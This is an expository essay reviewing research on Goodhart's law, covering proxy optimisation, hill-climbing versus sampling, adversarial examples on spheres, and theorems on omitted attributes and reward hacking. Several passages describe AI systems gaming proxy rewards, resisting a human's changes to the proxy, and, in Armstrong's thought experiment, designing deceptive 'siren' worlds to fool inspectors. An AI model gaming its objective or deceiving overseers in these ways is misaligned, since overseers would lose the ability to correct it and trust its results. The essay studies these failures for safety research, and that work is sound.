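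The true function was a network with random initial weights, trained for 5,000 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 on 1,023 uniformly sampled data points with random target values. This training was needed because networks with purely random weights were very smooth and very alike, so a proxy learned them too easily. The proxy was a second network, trained for 1,000 steps to match the true function at just 50 random points.

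They then drew a million points uniformly and made a second set by moving each point through 50 gradient steps on the proxy, again at a rate of 0.1. They sorted both sets into bands of proxy score 0.01 wide and compared the average true values within each band. They repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results. At the same proxy score, the climbed points fairly consistently had lower average true values than the random points.

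Two checks support the method. With large bands, Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen found a significant bias because the climbed points tended to score higher within each band. With bands 0.01 wide, the average scores of the two groups differed by no more than 0.01. In the second check, they replaced the gradient steps with best-of-100 selection, which should leave the true value at a given score unchanged, and they found that it did.

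They also trained a proxy to match the true function's gradients at the sampled points instead of its values. The result reversed, and the climbed points now had higher true value than random points with the same proxy score.

The slope formula explains the reversal fairly well. Fitting values at 50 points limits the error at those points, but a ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners alone, and between the fitted points the proxy's slopes can differ greatly from the true ones. Fitting gradients instead makes ∇W small, so most of what a climber gains is true value. However, small errors in slope can add up over a distance to a large error in level. A sampler relies on levels, so it does worse than the climber in this case.

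The extra information in the gradients would not by itself explain the reversal. Each gradient supplies ten numbers where a value supplies one, which would make the new proxy better overall, but the climber and the sampler use the same proxy in each comparison.

The formula can't predict the size of either result. A network trained to imitate V is unlikely to make errors that are independent of V, and ten dimensions are too few for random directions to be nearly perpendicular. Fifty steps may also move a point a long way. The write-up doesn't report the variances or slopes of the errors, which are needed to test the explanation, and it gives no figures for the size of the gap or the variation across the ten repetitions. It also doesn't mention what happened to points that the gradient steps moved outside the range from 0 to 1. If many points left the cube where both networks had been trained,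 part of the climbers' disadvantage in the first version may come from extrapolation, as in Maxwell's reservation, rather than from following the error inside the cube.

### Are random functions a fair model?

Another respondent thought random functions were the wrong setting for realistic cases of Goodhart's law. If people can observe only V plus some error, and know nothing useful about that error, they should still expect V to be highest where U is highest. The respondent therefore thought such a model contains no Goodhart problem.

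That is a fair objection to using random functions as a model of harm. With independent errors, each unit of score brings some true value on average, whether the point is found by sampling or by climbing. But the difference between 50 and 10 per cent remains. Even when choosing the highest-scoring point is the right decision for both a sampler and a climber, the climber gets much less true value than it would from a sampled point with the same score.

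The respondent preferred to start from a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which others. People choose a quantity in the middle of the graph that predicts good results and use it as their proxy. This works if every path from inputs to results runs through the proxy, but usually other quantities lie on parallel paths, and people sacrifice those to raise the proxy. The respondent's example was the old story of Soviet nail factories that met targets for the number of nails by making huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. The nails' value also depended on their size and strength, which the factories sacrificed. In the slope formula, such trade-offs make the slopes of V and W oppose each other, which does not happen on average with independent random functions.

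David Manheim agreed that random functions were a poor place to start, but he had also simulated causal graphs and found them little better. He had picked proxies from the middle of a graph, either at random or for their high correlation with the goal. He argued that real people don't choose measures that way, because they understand some of the causal structure but make mistakes in their reasoning or overlook a way for somebody to manipulate the measure. He said he had been studying what such failures look like and hadn't been thinking about gradient descent. Manheim had also tried Garrabrant's experiment with random polynomials and found nothing useful to say about the results, though he admitted he had a motive for blaming the approach.

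The first respondent suggested a reason for the disappointing graph simulations. In a graph with random settings, you can usually raise the proxy without giving anything up, because nobody has improved the rest of the system yet. Trade-offs appear only once people have used up the easy improvements. Most real systems have already been optimised to some extent, so a simulation ought to start from a partly optimised state. The same criticism applies to the slope calculation and to Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's experiment, since both start from random points.

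### An error that grows during the climb

*Tessellating Hills*, a post from early 2020 by a writer using the name DaemonicSigil, describes a landscape in which the error gets steeper as the search goes on. John Wentworth had argued that an imperfect search can give rise to patterns that exploit its imperfections to perpetuate themselves. He called them demons. DaemonicSigil wanted to see whether gradient descent on a fairly simple function could produce one, and chose

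L(x) = −x₀ + ε (x₁·splotch₁(x) + x₂·splotch₂(x) + … + x₁₆·splotch₁₆(x)).

Each splotch is a sum of five random sine waves and repeats every 2π in every direction. The constant ε is 0.0025. Gradient descent lowers L, so the score is −L. The post doesn't distinguish true value from error, but we can treat x₀ as the true value V and everything else as the error W.

All the variables start at zero, where W is almost flat, so apart from random noise, the first steps almost entirely raise x₀. Ridges in the splotches then deflect some of that movement into the other variables. For example, if the ridges of splotch₇ happen to direct the search towards larger values of x₇, splotch₇ gets more weight in the sum. Its ridges then become steeper and deflect the search more strongly in the same direction. By a rough calculation from the published settings, W becomes as steep as x₀ when any one of the other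 variables reaches about 30.

The post shows a single run of 5,000 steps. For the first 2,500, x₀ rose steadily while the other variables wandered. Then a self-reinforcing combination of splotches took over and grew rapidly until around step 4,000, when the search got stuck in a local valley and x₀ stopped rising.

Readers disputed the explanation. One reproduced the stall with a single splotch and a larger ε. This worried DaemonicSigil at first, because selection has nothing to choose between when there is only one splotch. But other random settings produced no stall, which DaemonicSigil took as a sign that selection was at work. The reader wasn't convinced, because the ridges in the example DaemonicSigil cited happened to lie exactly at right angles to x₀, which becomes exponentially less likely as dimensions are added. Progress in that example also slowed after about 15,000 steps. Perhaps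 the search simply gets caught on the first slanting ridge it meets.

Another reader suspected that the step size was responsible. In the published code, every gradient step has the same length before noise is added, so once the splotches are steep, most of each step follows their slope and x₀ changes little. With steps proportional to the slope, x₀ might have kept rising at its old rate. A third reader asked whether the effect would persist in 10,000 dimensions, where it is harder to get stuck in a local valley. Someone later ran the code with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 steps, and the search appeared to be heading for a valley, though this person wasn't sure the settings suited the larger problem.

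Nobody sampled the landscape at random, so the post can't show whether climbing gets less x₀ than sampling at an equal score. It adds to the slope formula a case where |∇W|² starts near zero and then grows because of the path the search takes, so measuring it at the start would give no warning. Writers on AI risk were still citing the post in 2023. When a reader pointed out that the feedback loop was built in, DaemonicSigil agreed that the model was contrived and showed little about how common such patterns are.

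### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Garrabrant's suspicion of local search came partly from adversarial examples. The clearest synthetic study of them is *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first released as *Adversarial Spheres*. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

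Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 20 million more, 10 million from each sphere. They then used gradients to search for errors. The search started from a random point and took small steps that increased the network's loss, returning to the sphere after each step so that the correct answer never changed. It stopped at the first error. On the inner sphere, the errors were on average only 0.18 away from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

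On its own, this shows that climbing can find something extremely rare, which was also true of the ladder. It becomes a matched comparison if the network is used to search for points on the outer sphere, with half the starting points drawn from each sphere. The score is then the network's confidence that a point is on the outer sphere, and the true value is whether it is. A sampler that draws points until the network accepts one will get a real outer-sphere point practically every time, as the 20 million tests show. A climber that must stay on its starting sphere is right only when it starts on the outer one. From the inner sphere, it needs to travel only about 0.18 to reach a point that the network wrongly accepts. If nearly every such climb succeeds, about half of the climber's results are false.

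Garrabrant suspected this pattern in human approval, and here a network takes the human's place. But the comparison favours the sampler in two ways. The climber can't leave its sphere, though moving 0.3 outwards would take it to the real outer sphere. It also stops as soon as the network accepts a point, while the sampler tends to overshoot, as it did on the ladder.

To find out how errors can be so rare and yet so close, Gilmer and colleagues studied a simpler network whose errors they could calculate. After a rotation of the input, it computes

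α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum is above 1. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.69 on the outer. The network therefore makes no errors anywhere if every α lies between 1/1.69, about 0.59, and 1. When they trained it on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million random tests, although well over half of its coefficients were outside that range.

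Suppose, to take invented values, that 100 of the 500 coefficients are 1.2, which is too high, and the other 400 are 0.8. A random point on the inner sphere has about a fifth of its squared length along the 100 directions with high coefficients. Its sum averages over all 500 coefficients and comes to about 0.88, so the network classifies it correctly. An error requires half of the squared length to lie along those 100 directions, and the chance of that in a random draw is below one in 10²⁰. A hill-climber can reach such a point by moving a distance of about 0.32, because each gradient step shifts the point towards those directions.

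### A climb that starts from a perfect network

The same simple network is also a trained example of the 2019 commenter's first problem, if the solutions are now settings of its weights. A setting counts as safe if the network makes no errors anywhere on either sphere. The proxy is the average loss on random points, and a lower loss is a better score.

Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a safe setting, where all 500 coefficients were correct, and kept training it with gradient descent. The average loss fell, as intended, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly and more and more coefficients moved out of range. After 1,000 steps, the setting was no longer safe, because the gradient search could find errors again.

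They attribute this to the training objective, which doesn't directly track accuracy. The network began with every answer right, but it gave inner-sphere points a 0.16 per cent probability of being on the outer sphere, so training could still reduce the loss slightly. It did so by making the network more confident on typical points, which made it do worse on extremely rare ones.

However, the direction of the climb depends on the data. When the same kind of network was trained from an ordinary start with an unlimited supply of fresh data points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range. The experiment did not include drawing random weights until a network reached the same loss, so it is unknown whether sampling would have produced a safe network more often or less often than gradient descent.

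### How close the errors have to be

The distance of 0.18 might seem to reveal a flaw in the network. Gilmer and colleagues proved that it mostly doesn't. For any classifier that makes errors on a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above average that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent puts the nearest error within about 0.10 of an average point. An error rate of one in ten million extends the limit only to about 0.23. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even a small cap around a pole must reach almost to the equator. The authors trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Wherever they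 could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the limit.

The theorem guarantees that errors exist nearby, but hill-climbing finds them only if a slope leads to them. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) formalises this distinction. It separates how much data lies within a given distance of a failure from how easily a particular search can reach that failure using local information, and either can be high when the other is low. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't measure how often the two differ in practice. In the sphere experiments, errors were both nearby and reachable, since the gradient search found them about as close as the geometry allows.

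The errors that a climber can exploit on the spheres problem come from the learned proxy, since better classifiers exist. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes one based on distances between points. Random points on the inner sphere are nearly all about 1.41 apart, while those on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Linking every pair closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer points isolated. The resulting classifier makes almost no errors, even on adversarial inputs, and needs only a modest amount of data. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) also uses the spheres as a test case, because the best achievable result is known.

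### From spheres to images

The geometric explanation is weaker for real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The set covers 1 per cent of the data but is 6.59 away from the average image. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The trained network's errors are therefore much closer to the images than its error rate requires, and something other than geometry must explain the difference. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry" and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself.

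An image classifier's error rate under random noise can indicate how close its nearest error is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared the errors that classifiers make on noisy images with those that a gradient search finds. For a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, the noise level and error rate exactly determine the distance from the original image to the nearest error. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value causes errors 1 per cent of the time, that distance is 0.23. The same noise typically moves an image with 3,072 pixel values by about 5.54, so the nearest error is more than twenty times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

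Trained networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the linear prediction was close for most test images in two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The largest deviation was in a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained against adversarial examples; its errors were further away than predicted. In a two-dimensional slice through one of the images, an error found with noise and an error found with gradients were in the same connected region, and differed only in that the gradient error was nearer to the original image.

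In these classifiers, at least, sampling with enough noise finds the same regions of error as local search, which complicates the idea that local search has its own kind of failure. But the share of bad results can still differ greatly, because a sampler lands in those regions in 1 per cent of its draws, while a climber can move towards them from almost any starting point.

The role of dimension is also less settled than the spheres suggest. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends geometric arguments to networks with random weights, which suggests that nearby errors can arise without training. But *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that robust classifiers are possible when each class occupies a small part of the space. In one of its examples on a sphere in 100 dimensions, concentrating both classes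 this way gives a classifier that withstands quite large changes to its input.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested both ideas on real images by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes. For a range of network designs, the change needed to fool the classifier became smaller as resolution rose, even though each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the space, which should in principle make robust classification easier. Forcing the classifier to give one particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and this gap also narrowed with resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the design of the networks or the interaction between high-dimensional geometry and the data.

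## Climbs that first help and then harm

The nail factories in the 2019 discussion failed because their target counted nails but ignored their size, and both used up the same iron, not because the proxy's error spiked. A designer can build a landscape on this principle using only smooth slopes. The proxy must omit something people want, and that thing must share a budget with what the proxy measures.

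### A budget of ten

Let a and b be the non-negative amounts of two goods, which together can't exceed 10. The true value is V = √a + √b, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The proxy is U = √a, which ignores b. A solution is unsafe if b is below 1. On a chart of a against b, the possible solutions fill a triangle of area 50 and the safe ones fill a smaller triangle of area 40.5, so 81 per cent of solutions are safe.

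A climb starts at (2, 2). The proxy increases only with a, so the climb raises a and keeps b at 2 until it reaches the budget limit at (8, 2). From there, a can increase only if b decreases, so the climb moves along the budget line to (10, 0).

| Point on the climb | Proxy score | True value | Unsafe share of random draws with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 12.5% |
| (8, 2) | 2.83 | 4.24 | 50% |
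| (9, 1) | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 | 100% |

True value rises by half on the first leg, then loses most of that gain on the second. The trade-off between the two goods appears only when the budget runs out, which fits the 2019 respondent's point about easy improvements. The climb ends at (10, 0) from any starting point. If it starts at the best solution, (5, 5), where true value is 4.47, it lowers true value from the first step.

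Random sampling is no safer than hill-climbing at the highest scores. A score above 3 requires more than 9 units of a, which leaves less than 1 for b. About one random draw in a hundred scores that high, and all of those draws are unsafe. As with the ladder, further optimisation is dangerous in this landscape whichever method is used.

At lower scores, climbing is safer than random sampling. Of the climbs that start below a = 8, one in six is unsafe when it reaches a = 8, compared with half of the random draws with a = 8. This is because a climb changes b only when it has to, whereas a random draw with a large a has little room left for b.

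The remedy is therefore to stop earlier, but the best place to stop depends on where the climb starts. A climb from (2, 7) reaches the budget line at (3, 7), with a true value of 4.38. If the climb continues, the true value rises to 4.47 at (5, 5) and then falls.

Large errors don't cause this, because the proxy's error is −√b, which is never above zero. In some formal accounts of Goodhart's law, the outcome depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reviews that work and proposes a formalisation that doesn't assume the goal and the error are independent. A shared budget is a good reason to drop that assumption, because a high value of a forces a low value of b, which makes the goal and the error dependent.

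### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains the best-known general result about goods that a proxy omits. In its model, a human gives a robot a proxy to optimise. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the human wants more of each. The model assumes the following:

- The human's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
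- A constraint limits which states are possible. Every attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows, so the attributes compete.
- Each attribute has a floor.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them.
- The robot moves the world continuously through possible states, and eventually brings the proxy as close to its highest possible value as anyone could ask. If the proxy has no highest value, it grows without limit.

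Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot's path settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further to raise an included one. This happens to b in the budget example. They note that the result need not be bad, since a floor may be harmless.

The second theorem gives a condition under which optimising the proxy is bad. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Then for any u, however low, and any omitted attribute, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or below. The converse also holds, in that without compactness the guarantee fails for some proxy.

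The budget example illustrates this if we change the true value to −2^(−a) − 2^(−b) and let b go below zero. The true value is then −0.5 at (2, 2) and about −0.25 at (8, 2). With a floor of 0 for b, the climb ends at a true value of about −1. With a floor of −10, it ends at (20, −10) with a true value of about −1,024, and with a floor of −20, it ends below −1,000,000. If the true value were a + b, compactness would fail. The state (1,000, −990) would be as good as (10, 0), and the robot could keep lowering b to raise a forever without doing any harm.

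The proof uses compactness to show that, among the possible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the robot can still reduce an omitted attribute in that state to increase an included one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. The proof doesn't depend on the path taken between states, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the result holds for any optimisation algorithm. A random sampler with unlimited computing power would do just as much damage if it kept selecting states with higher scores.

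One example of the model is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. When the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. The loss in this example is limited, however. If the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, maximising it sets those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero. Total utility is then about 14.1, compared with a best possible 20. The arbitrarily large losses in the theorem require attributes that can fall much lower than this constraint permits.

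According to NeurIPS's 2020 meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reviewers were mostly positive, but some doubted that the results applied to current real-world settings or found the conditions hard to interpret. The second complaint seems fair, because compactness is easy to state but it's hard to say whether the things people value have it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the first theorem to an economy run by an AI system that maximises only one of two kinds of consumption. The other kind uses resources and adds nothing to the system's objective, so it drops to its minimum, typically zero. The omitted good could be fresh water or oxygen. If people need some minimum amount to survive, they die out when supply falls below that level, which corresponds to b falling below 1. In one variant, producing one kind without the other requires a technology that doesn't exist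 yet. Until someone discovers it, the system cannot make the harmful trade, so a long record of good results would be weak evidence of what comes next.

### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is a robot that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. In the budget example, holding b at 2 ends the climb at (8, 2), just before true value starts to fall. If the omitted attributes stay fixed and the proxy values the included ones as the human does, every gain in proxy score is an equal gain in utility. As with the vase, nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this remedy to remain hard to implement.

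The second remedy is regular supervision. At fixed intervals, the human looks at the state of the world and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This gives no guarantee against the worst possible robot, which might destroy much of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy before the next check. The human's safest choice is then to switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing.

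To get a better result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot, one that takes from omitted attributes only what it uses on included ones. The human should then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility per unit of the shared resource. They prove that any sufficiently small move by an efficient robot that raises this proxy also raises utility. At (8, 2), a little extra budget adds twice as much utility in b as in a, so the human would change the proxy to √b. The robot would move budget back to b, and the human would stop it at (5, 5), where both goods have the same sensitivity and utility is at its maximum.

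Supervision works in the model only if the robot doesn't move far between checks and doesn't prevent the human from changing the proxy. The human must also know which attributes matter most at the moment, which requires some knowledge of the slopes of V. The two remedies can be combined by having the human repeatedly give the robot the most and the least sensitive attributes while the robot holds everything else constant. This process converges on the best possible state if utility and the constraint have suitable curvature.

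### Proxies that leave nothing out

Including everything people value in a proxy may not avoid the problem, because the proxy can still combine those things too simply. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) examines the conditions under which maximising a proxy does harm and suggests that they are a problem for applying decision theory. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report that Neth found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work insightful but too narrow in the proxies it considers.

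In the budget example, including both goods in the proxy isn't enough to make its maximum safe. If the proxy becomes √a + 0.1√b, it rises with both goods, but its maximum is at about (9.9, 0.1), which is still unsafe. The maximum has b at 1 or more only if the weight on √b is at least a third of the weight on √a.

Cross and colleagues prove a general version for a bounded set of possible states. They consider proxies that rise with every attribute but may weigh the attributes differently from people. Depending on the proxy, full optimisation can lead to any state on the frontier, where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. So some proxy brings human value down to a level η or below exactly when the frontier contains a state that people value at η or less. In one example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some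 proxy that rises with both is highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

This is milder than the earlier theorem because the search ends on the frontier. In the budget example, true value can't end below 3.16, though it is 0 at (0, 0). A proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if that state is also on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues describe as possible but "not terribly natural". They prove only that harmful proxies exist. Their model has no distribution over proxies, so it can't be used to estimate how often training would produce a harmful one. Their definition of a harmful proxy requires every optimiser to reach the bad result in the limit, so, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, it does not distinguish climbing from sampling.

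A very small error in a proxy reward can determine what the agent does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through an instrumental state on the way to its goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the agent then stays in an ordinary state for a very long time before it can try again. Suppose the proxy reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step in the instrumental state. The agent then earns the highest average proxy reward by staying in the instrumental state and never reaching the goal.

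### Policies as points in a solid

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked how often a climb helps first and harms later. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states, chooses an action in each and receives rewards. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and this rule may be partly random.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, and its corners are policies that involve no randomness. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that state. Each reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and training is a climb in that direction.

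Karwowski and colleagues measure the quality of a proxy by the angle between its direction and that of the true reward, ignoring any components along which no policy can move. At an angle of zero, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically. If the angle is below 90 degrees, a climb that starts inside the polytope raises both at first. When the climb reaches the polytope's boundary, the steepest path still open runs along that boundary, and following it may lower the true reward.

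The triangle from the budget example is a small polytope, provided the proxy and the true value are linear. Let the proxy be a and the true value a + 2b, so the angle between them is 63 degrees. From (2, 2), the climb again goes to (8, 2) and then (10, 0), while true value goes from 6 to 12 to 10. If the true value is a + b/2 instead, the angle is only 27 degrees, and true value rises throughout, from 3 to 9 to 10. The threshold is 45 degrees, the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the wall. True value can fall along a wall only if the proxy's angle to the true value is larger than its angle to that perpendicular.

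A climb in a larger polytope hits many walls. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path. The path therefore hits later walls at angles closer to perpendicular, and true reward becomes more likely to fall as the climb continues. The researchers expect ordinary training algorithms to follow the steepest path only roughly.

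To see how often true reward fell, they generated many small environments, including grids, cliffs, trees and random networks with up to 512 states. For each environment they drew two random reward functions. One was the true reward, and ten blends of the two served as proxies, each further from the true reward than the last. They then computed policies under increasing optimisation pressure, from nearly random behaviour to the best policy for the proxy. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 results.

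That figure is specific to this mixture of environments and proxies, which includes proxies almost identical to the true reward, and it counts any fall, however small. It is good evidence that the pattern doesn't need a contrived reward function, but not an estimate for real tasks, where neither rewards nor their errors are random. Experiments with learned reward models have found similar curves in language models. Karwowski and colleagues did not compare their policies with random draws at equal proxy reward. Such a comparison would show little at the end of training, because every method that finds the proxy's best policy reaches the same corner, unless several policies tie for best.

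### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this geometry. Designers don't know the direction of the true reward, but suppose they know that it is within an angle θ of the proxy. Training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below

sin θ × |R|,

where |R| is the length of the proxy's direction. Below that rate, some reward function within the angle θ would lose from the next step. Above it, all of them gain.

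In the triangle with proxy a, the gain is 1 per unit of distance on the first leg and 0.71 along the budget line. If the designers know only that the angle is at most 65 degrees, the limit is 0.91, so training stops at (8, 2). Stopping there is right if the true value is a + 2b, which would have fallen from 12 to 10. If the true value is a + b/2, stopping there gives up a rise from 9 to 10. If the designers wrongly believe that the angle is at most 30 degrees, the limit is 0.5, so the climb continues to (10, 0) and the rule gives no protection.

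In the experiments, where θ was known, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. But stopping early lost, on average, about 10 per cent of the true reward in random networks, 20 per cent in trees, 30 per cent in the ordinary grids and 44 per cent beside cliffs. Results varied widely. In random networks, half of the runs lost almost nothing. Some runs on every type of environment did better by stopping, while others lost almost all of their reward. The losses arise because the rule protects against the worst reward function within the angle, and most of the others would still have increased after it stopped. Losses were smaller when the proxy was known to be close to the true reward.

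They also proposed training directly for the worst case, which amounts to rewarding movement in the proxy's direction and penalising movement at right angles to it. Both methods require calculating how often a policy takes each action in each state, which takes a lot of computation in a large environment. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains against a worst-case reward, but estimates these frequencies by training a discriminator, a network that compares the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy.

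A more direct approach is to measure the true reward during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on language models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. A value near 1 is a good sign, and a drift towards 0 or below is a warning. In the budget example, the correlation is exactly 1 on the first leg and close to −1 on the second. This method requires no assumption about angles, but it does require true rewards throughout training, and the warning will come late if the window still contains much of the first leg. A related measure in the same paper is calibrated on the first tenth of training, on the assumption that the two rewards move together during that time.

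Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, apply the idea of stopping short to the agent's capability. They study agents with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Their baseline is a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained neural network. A humanoid robot controlled by such a policy would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot maximising an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. Under their conditions, making the objective safe would take an impractically large amount of information about human preferences, but limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

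The policies chosen without knowledge of the environment are nearly all harmless but achieve very little of the objective, like the safe majority in the 2019 reply. Marklund and colleagues' capable agent knows the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, without hill-climbing. Drawing random policies until one matched that reward would carry the same danger, but it would take a very long time.

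## Problems in which local search is the safer method

Swapping the labels on the top-scoring solutions in the 1,000-solution problem made hill-climbing the much safer method. One reply to Garrabrant in 2019 gave a reason to expect real problems to resemble this relabelled version.

### Water running downhill

The respondent compared local search to water that starts at a random point in the United States and flows downhill. The water is much more likely to end at the mouth of the Mississippi than in Death Valley, because a broad network of slopes drains into the river. Lower ground represents a better solution, so Death Valley, which is below sea level, is the better of the two, but few starting points lead to it. Picking random points on a map ignores the slopes, so it hits equal areas of the two places equally often.

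The respondent applied this to Garrabrant's procedure B, in which the search optimises a rocket for a modelled human's approval. A design might win approval because the rocket works, or because its shape spells out a message that sways the experimenter. A working rocket probably has many almost-working designs leading up to it, while a small change is more likely to ruin a message. The respondent therefore expected local search to give much safer results than sampling. The respondent expected much less difference between the methods in procedure A, where the search optimises only the written specifications.

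Rockets are complicated, so almost-working ones might be rarer than convincing messages. The respondent thought the slopes could still make gradient descent safer in that case. As an invented example, suppose 100 designs in a million would win approval, of which 90 are messages and ten are working rockets. A sampler that draws designs at random until one wins approval gets a message 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 1,000 almost-working designs lead up to each working rocket, only ten designs lead up to each message, and climbs from anywhere else stall and start again. Counting the approved designs themselves, 10,010 starting points then lead to working rockets and 990 to messages, so a climber gets a message 9 per cent of the time.

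The basin-to-volume ratio is 1,001 for working rockets and 11 for messages. The whole argument depends on the assumption that good designs have the larger ratio.

### Which slopes the search follows

Hill-climbing on approval moves toward designs that the modelled human rates more highly, whether or not they are better rockets. Almost-working rockets help the search only if the modelled human prefers them to slightly worse ones. An engineer who studies the drawings might do so, but one who only watches test flights may give the same zero to every rocket that explodes. Persuasion, however, may well come in degrees, and a design that flatters the experimenter a little could win a little approval.

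A fragile message can also have a large basin, which the argument overlooks. If slight changes ruin a message, few designs close to it win approval, so its volume is small and a sampler is unlikely to find it. A climber's chance of finding it depends instead on how far the slopes below it extend, and those can be long even when the top is narrow, as with Maxwell's spikes on broad bases. The errors in Gilmer and colleagues' spheres experiment were likewise very rare in random draws but easy to reach by climbing.

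If we replace the 90 messages in the rocket example with a single one that 20,000 designs lead up to, the sampler gets a message only 9 per cent of the time, but the climber gets one 67 per cent of the time. The message is now as fragile as a design can be, and climbing is the more dangerous method. The respondent said that neither method would be better in every case, and that which is better depends on how the proxy's landscape compares with the true value. The guess about rockets is plausible, but nobody in the discussion measured how many designs lead up to a message.

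### Searching everything

Another argument against non-local search concerns searching every possible plan for the one with the highest score. Stuart Armstrong introduced it with a thought experiment in which an evil AI system can only design future worlds, which people inspect and then accept or reject. The AI designs a "siren world" that seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering. This should be possible because the inspectors' criteria, including every check they might think of, are far simpler than a whole world, which leaves plenty of room to hide things.

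Armstrong then removes the evil system from the example. Any siren world it could design is already among the possible worlds, so an exhaustive search will find it. He accepts that good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, since hiding misery takes extra machinery. But he thinks the highest scores would go to what he calls marketing worlds, in which everything goes toward impressing the inspector. People in a truly happy world don't spend their days announcing that they are happy, and a world where they did might score higher. One later reader observed that this assumes a trade-off between what the criteria measure and what they leave out, which is also present in the budget of ten.

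This problem is more generally called an unforeseen maximum. A designer considers some options, sees that the best-scoring one is good, and adopts the score as the system's goal. The system then searches more options and finds a bad one that scores higher. At a conference in 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI system should maximise how much better it becomes at compressing what it observes. He expected this goal to motivate science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied that the system would score higher by building devices that encrypt long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The data look random and can't be compressed until the key appears, after which they compress to almost nothing, so the gain is very large.

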